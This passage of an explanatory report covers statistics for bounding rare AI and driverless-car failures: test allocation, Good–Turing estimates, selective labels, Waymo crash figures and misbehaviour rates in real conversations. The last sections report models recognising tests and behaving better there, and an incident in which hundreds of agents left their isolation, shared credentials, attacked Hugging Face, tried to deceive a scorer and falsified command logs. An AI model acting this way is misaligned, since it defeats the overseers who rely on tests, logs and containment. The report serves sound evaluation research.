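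The proportions also determine the upper bound on the overall failure rate when no test fails. If each class makes up a share w of real use and has m tests, the bound is about three times the largest value of w/m. If two-medicine questions make up 20% of real use but only 30 of the 3,000 tests, the bound is 3 × 0.2/30, or 2%. Giving them 600 tests and all other questions 2,400 lowers it to 0.1%, the lowest possible with 3,000 tests. A team that gives a difficult class more than its share of tests is more likely to find failures there, but if no test fails, its bound on the overall rate is higher.

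Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes until the failure rate is probably the same for all samples within a class, but accepts that this can hardly be done systematically. This is a serious limitation for rare failures. The garbled drug name in the earlier example would fall into some ordinary class, such as questions about one medicine, and getting that class's proportion right would not make the name appear in the test. Rough proportions are more useful for correcting average accuracy, and Wiesbrock reports experiments in which even rough statistical models did much better than combinatorial ones.

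### Failure types that have not appeared yet

Testers can estimate how often a new type of failure will appear without knowing what it will be. If N₁ types of failure each appeared exactly once in n runs, the chance that the next run shows a new type is about N₁/n. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. With five such types in 10,000 runs, the chance is about 5 in 10,000. At the pharmacy's million uses a day, about 500 uses daily would end in a type of failure that did not appear in the test.

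This works because a run picked at random from the 10,000 has a 5 in 10,000 chance of containing a failure type found in none of the others. If the runs are independent draws from one distribution, that run is no different from a new run that follows 9,999 others, so the same figure estimates the chance that a new run contains an unseen failure type. The estimate has a standard error of about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where n is the number of runs and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of failure types that appeared exactly once and exactly twice. If N₁ is 5 and N₂ is 2, the standard error is 3 in 10,000, so the estimate of 5 in 10,000 is rough.

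The estimate applies to real use only if the test cases come from the deployment distribution. The testers must also decide beforehand what counts as a separate type of failure. If they treat an overdose of each medicine as its own type, they will have more types that appeared once than if they group all overdoses together. The estimate does not measure how severe the new types will be. If testing finds no failures, the estimate is zero, so the rule of three is more useful in that case.

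Adaptive test generation, in which earlier results influence later test cases, biases the estimate. Suppose the testers take the five failure types that appeared once and run 20 rewordings of each failing question. Most of the five will probably appear again, so N₁ falls to nearly zero, although the assistant hasn't changed and the unseen failures are as common as before. A program that searches for unfamiliar failures can instead find many types once each, which makes new types seem more common than they are in real use. Testers can avoid both errors by calculating the estimate from a separate random sample that earlier results don't influence.

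### Outcomes known only for some cases

Even a representative set of cases can mislead if the testers learn the outcome of only some of them. A bank has to grant a loan to find out whether the applicant would repay it. The pharmacy chain may find out about a dangerous dose only if the customer reports it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) works out what such data can show about expected shortfall (ES), which the paper calls conditional value-at-risk.

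Without an assumption about the hidden outcomes, the data may not show which of two models is better. Suppose a bank knows the outcome for a quarter of its applicants, and half of these defaulted. A model that always predicts repayment and a model that always predicts default are each wrong in half the known cases. If all the hidden applicants would repay, the first model has an average error of 0.25 over its worst half of cases, and the second has an average error of 1. If all of them would default, the two figures swap. More data of the same kind could not show which assumption is true.

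Mansouri therefore sets a limit, Γ, on how much the hidden cases can differ from the observed ones. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of the outcome in hidden cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in observed ones. If 1% of the customers who respond to the pharmacy's follow-up received a dangerous dose and Γ is 3, the rate among similar customers who don't respond is between 0.34% and 2.9%. For any Γ, Mansouri derives the lowest and highest ES compatible with the data, and proves that every value in between is compatible too. If Γ is 1, the range is a single value.

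In simulations with a Γ of 2 and losses between 0 and 1, Mansouri raised the number of cases from 1,000 to 100,000. The interval that allowed for both sampling error and hidden outcomes narrowed from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

Narrowing that part requires assuming a smaller Γ or observing more of the hidden outcomes. Assuming a smaller Γ takes no extra data, but it can lead to confident mistakes. Mansouri took loans with known outcomes, hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that corresponded to a Γ of 3, and compared three prediction models. With Γ set to 1, the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With Γ set correctly to 3, it ranked the models in 37 of the 60 comparisons for the worst 5% of losses, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided.

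Collecting more outcomes helps most when testers choose which cases to follow up. Mansouri's rule prioritises cases whose outcomes are most uncertain and would most change the losses above a chosen threshold, allowing for the cost of finding each outcome. In the loan data, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes by this rule removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty for a fixed model and threshold, compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random. For the pharmacy chain, this would mean calling customers who asked about doses before those who asked about opening times.

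Neither remedy works well for kinds of cases with no observed outcomes. Mansouri also studied 390,644 loan applications to LendingClub from 2012, of which only 53,367 led to loans with known outcomes. Among those loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest ES of the three models. Across all applicants, it had the highest estimated ES, even with a Γ of 1. But none of the 180,903 applicants with recorded credit scores below 660 received a loan, so their estimated losses are extrapolated from other applicants.

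A narrow range can be a poor objective. A model that forecasts a 50% chance of default for everyone has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not they default, so its ES is known to be exactly 0.25, far below the roughly 0.85 of the models trained on the loan data. But its average squared error is also 0.25, compared with about 0.135 for the trained models, and it doesn't distinguish between applicants.

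### Systems that recognise a test

The capped bound assumes that a system handles a given case the same way in tests as in use. A system that recognises tests and behaves better in them violates this assumption. The website AI Productivity reports that GPT-5 predicted it was in an evaluation in 10% of standard tests, and GPT-5.1 in 4%. The rate for GPT-5 was substantially lower in tests built from real conversations. Williams and colleagues built their simulation from real conversations partly because these contain few cues that reveal a test.

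The effect of a 10% average recognition rate depends on which cases the model recognises as tests. Suppose it never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 10% of cases, the measured failure rate is 10% too low, which is negligible beside the other errors. But if that 10% includes 99 of every 100 cases in which it would otherwise fail, the measured rate is 100 times too low. This could happen because dangerous requests are often the most artificial part of a test. A model may also recognise some tests without saying so, in which case the rate at which it says it is being tested would be lower than its recognition rate.

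Replaying real conversations works well against the obvious cues. But according to AI Productivity, OpenAI accepts that the method can't detect some kinds of misalignment, such as a model deliberately doing badly on tests of its abilities.

### Driverless miles as a sample

In deployment, a system has no test to recognise and its cases come from real customers, but the record still covers only particular places, a particular period and particular versions of the system. The longest such record for driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs taxis in five US areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance, using counts calculated from the company's percentages.

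| Severity of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Statistically settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% | Yes |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% | Yes |
| Death alone | Not given | Not given | Not given | No |

Waymo has had only three serious crashes, but that is enough to settle the comparison with human drivers, who would have had many more over the same distance. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even at the upper end, Waymo's rate is about 85% below the human rate. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths. Even if it had no deaths, its mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed, based on the national death rate.

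When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it weights the human crash rates by where its cars travel, because those rates vary by place. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo's cars drive, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Weighting can't correct for conditions missing from the record. The comparison leaves out freeways. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results also don't show how safely the cars would drive in a Minnesota winter.

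*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares driverless cars with human drivers, using data from about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Per mile, they had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, their crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes a person would have reported, and they could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their mileage.

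The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways, where Waymo did not run driverless cars during that study. It adds that these cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries did, so empty cars probably explain little of the reduction in injuries. The objection about freeways stands, because more miles on city streets would not show how the cars perform on freeways.

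### Misbehaviour in real and replayed conversations

Developers of language models have begun to measure rare misbehaviour in real traffic too. The rate of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4, 35.2 per 100,000, came from such measurements. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it estimates rates from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model. In a sample of 200,000, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases, with a relative standard error of 12%. A rate of 1 in 200,000 would produce one case on average, but 37% of such samples would contain none.

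In the post, OpenAI also tested whether public conversations can replace private ones. It took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies. An automated judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI compared the results with its estimates from real traffic. The company warns that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures as current private ones, or may bring them out at different rates. Finding no failures would therefore bound the failure rate only for WildChat users.

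Williams and colleagues used replayed private conversations to predict how rates of misbehaviour would change with GPT-5.4. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions from deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is good evidence that realistic cases improve forecasts of behaviour common enough to measure, but weaker evidence about severe failures too rare to appear in either sample.

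Replaying an agent's work is also harder than replaying a conversation, because an agent acts on files, websites and other programs. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) describes an extension that simulates the responses of the tools a coding agent uses. A simulated tool can return only the kinds of response its designers allowed for, so the test could miss failures that depend on how real tools and other agents behave.

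### A failure involving hundreds of agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, describes what happened. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked.

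Testing the agents one at a time could not have shown how they behaved as a group. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

The number of agents running together is part of the deployment distribution. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a shared channel, and every other agent then starts using it. The chance of seeing a channel open is 1% in 100 separate tests of one agent, but 86% in a single run of 20,000 agents.

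The failure rate calculated from these figures depends on the choice of denominator. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, compared with at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. Neither figure estimates how often such an attack will happen, because the 700 agents influenced one another and belong to one incident. Estimating that would require a sample of runs with many agents and a shared channel, and the investigators did not count how many such runs ended without an attack. If there had been 100 comparable, independent runs, for example, one attack would give a 95% interval of 0.025% to 5.4% for the attack rate. Even this interval would be unreliable, because the investigators chose this run after learning of the attack. Their investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

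Ordinary users also don't set thousands of agents impossible tasks with a scorer to deceive, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower. The agents knew they were being tested, and trying to beat the scoring made their behaviour worse, so recognising a test can raise a measured failure rate as well as lower it.

The incident also shows that agents can damage the evidence testers rely on. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of the commands agents had run in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but they could not rule out having missed more elaborate cases.

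One incident is enough to refute a guarantee. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer promise that their agents won't band together and escape a test environment.
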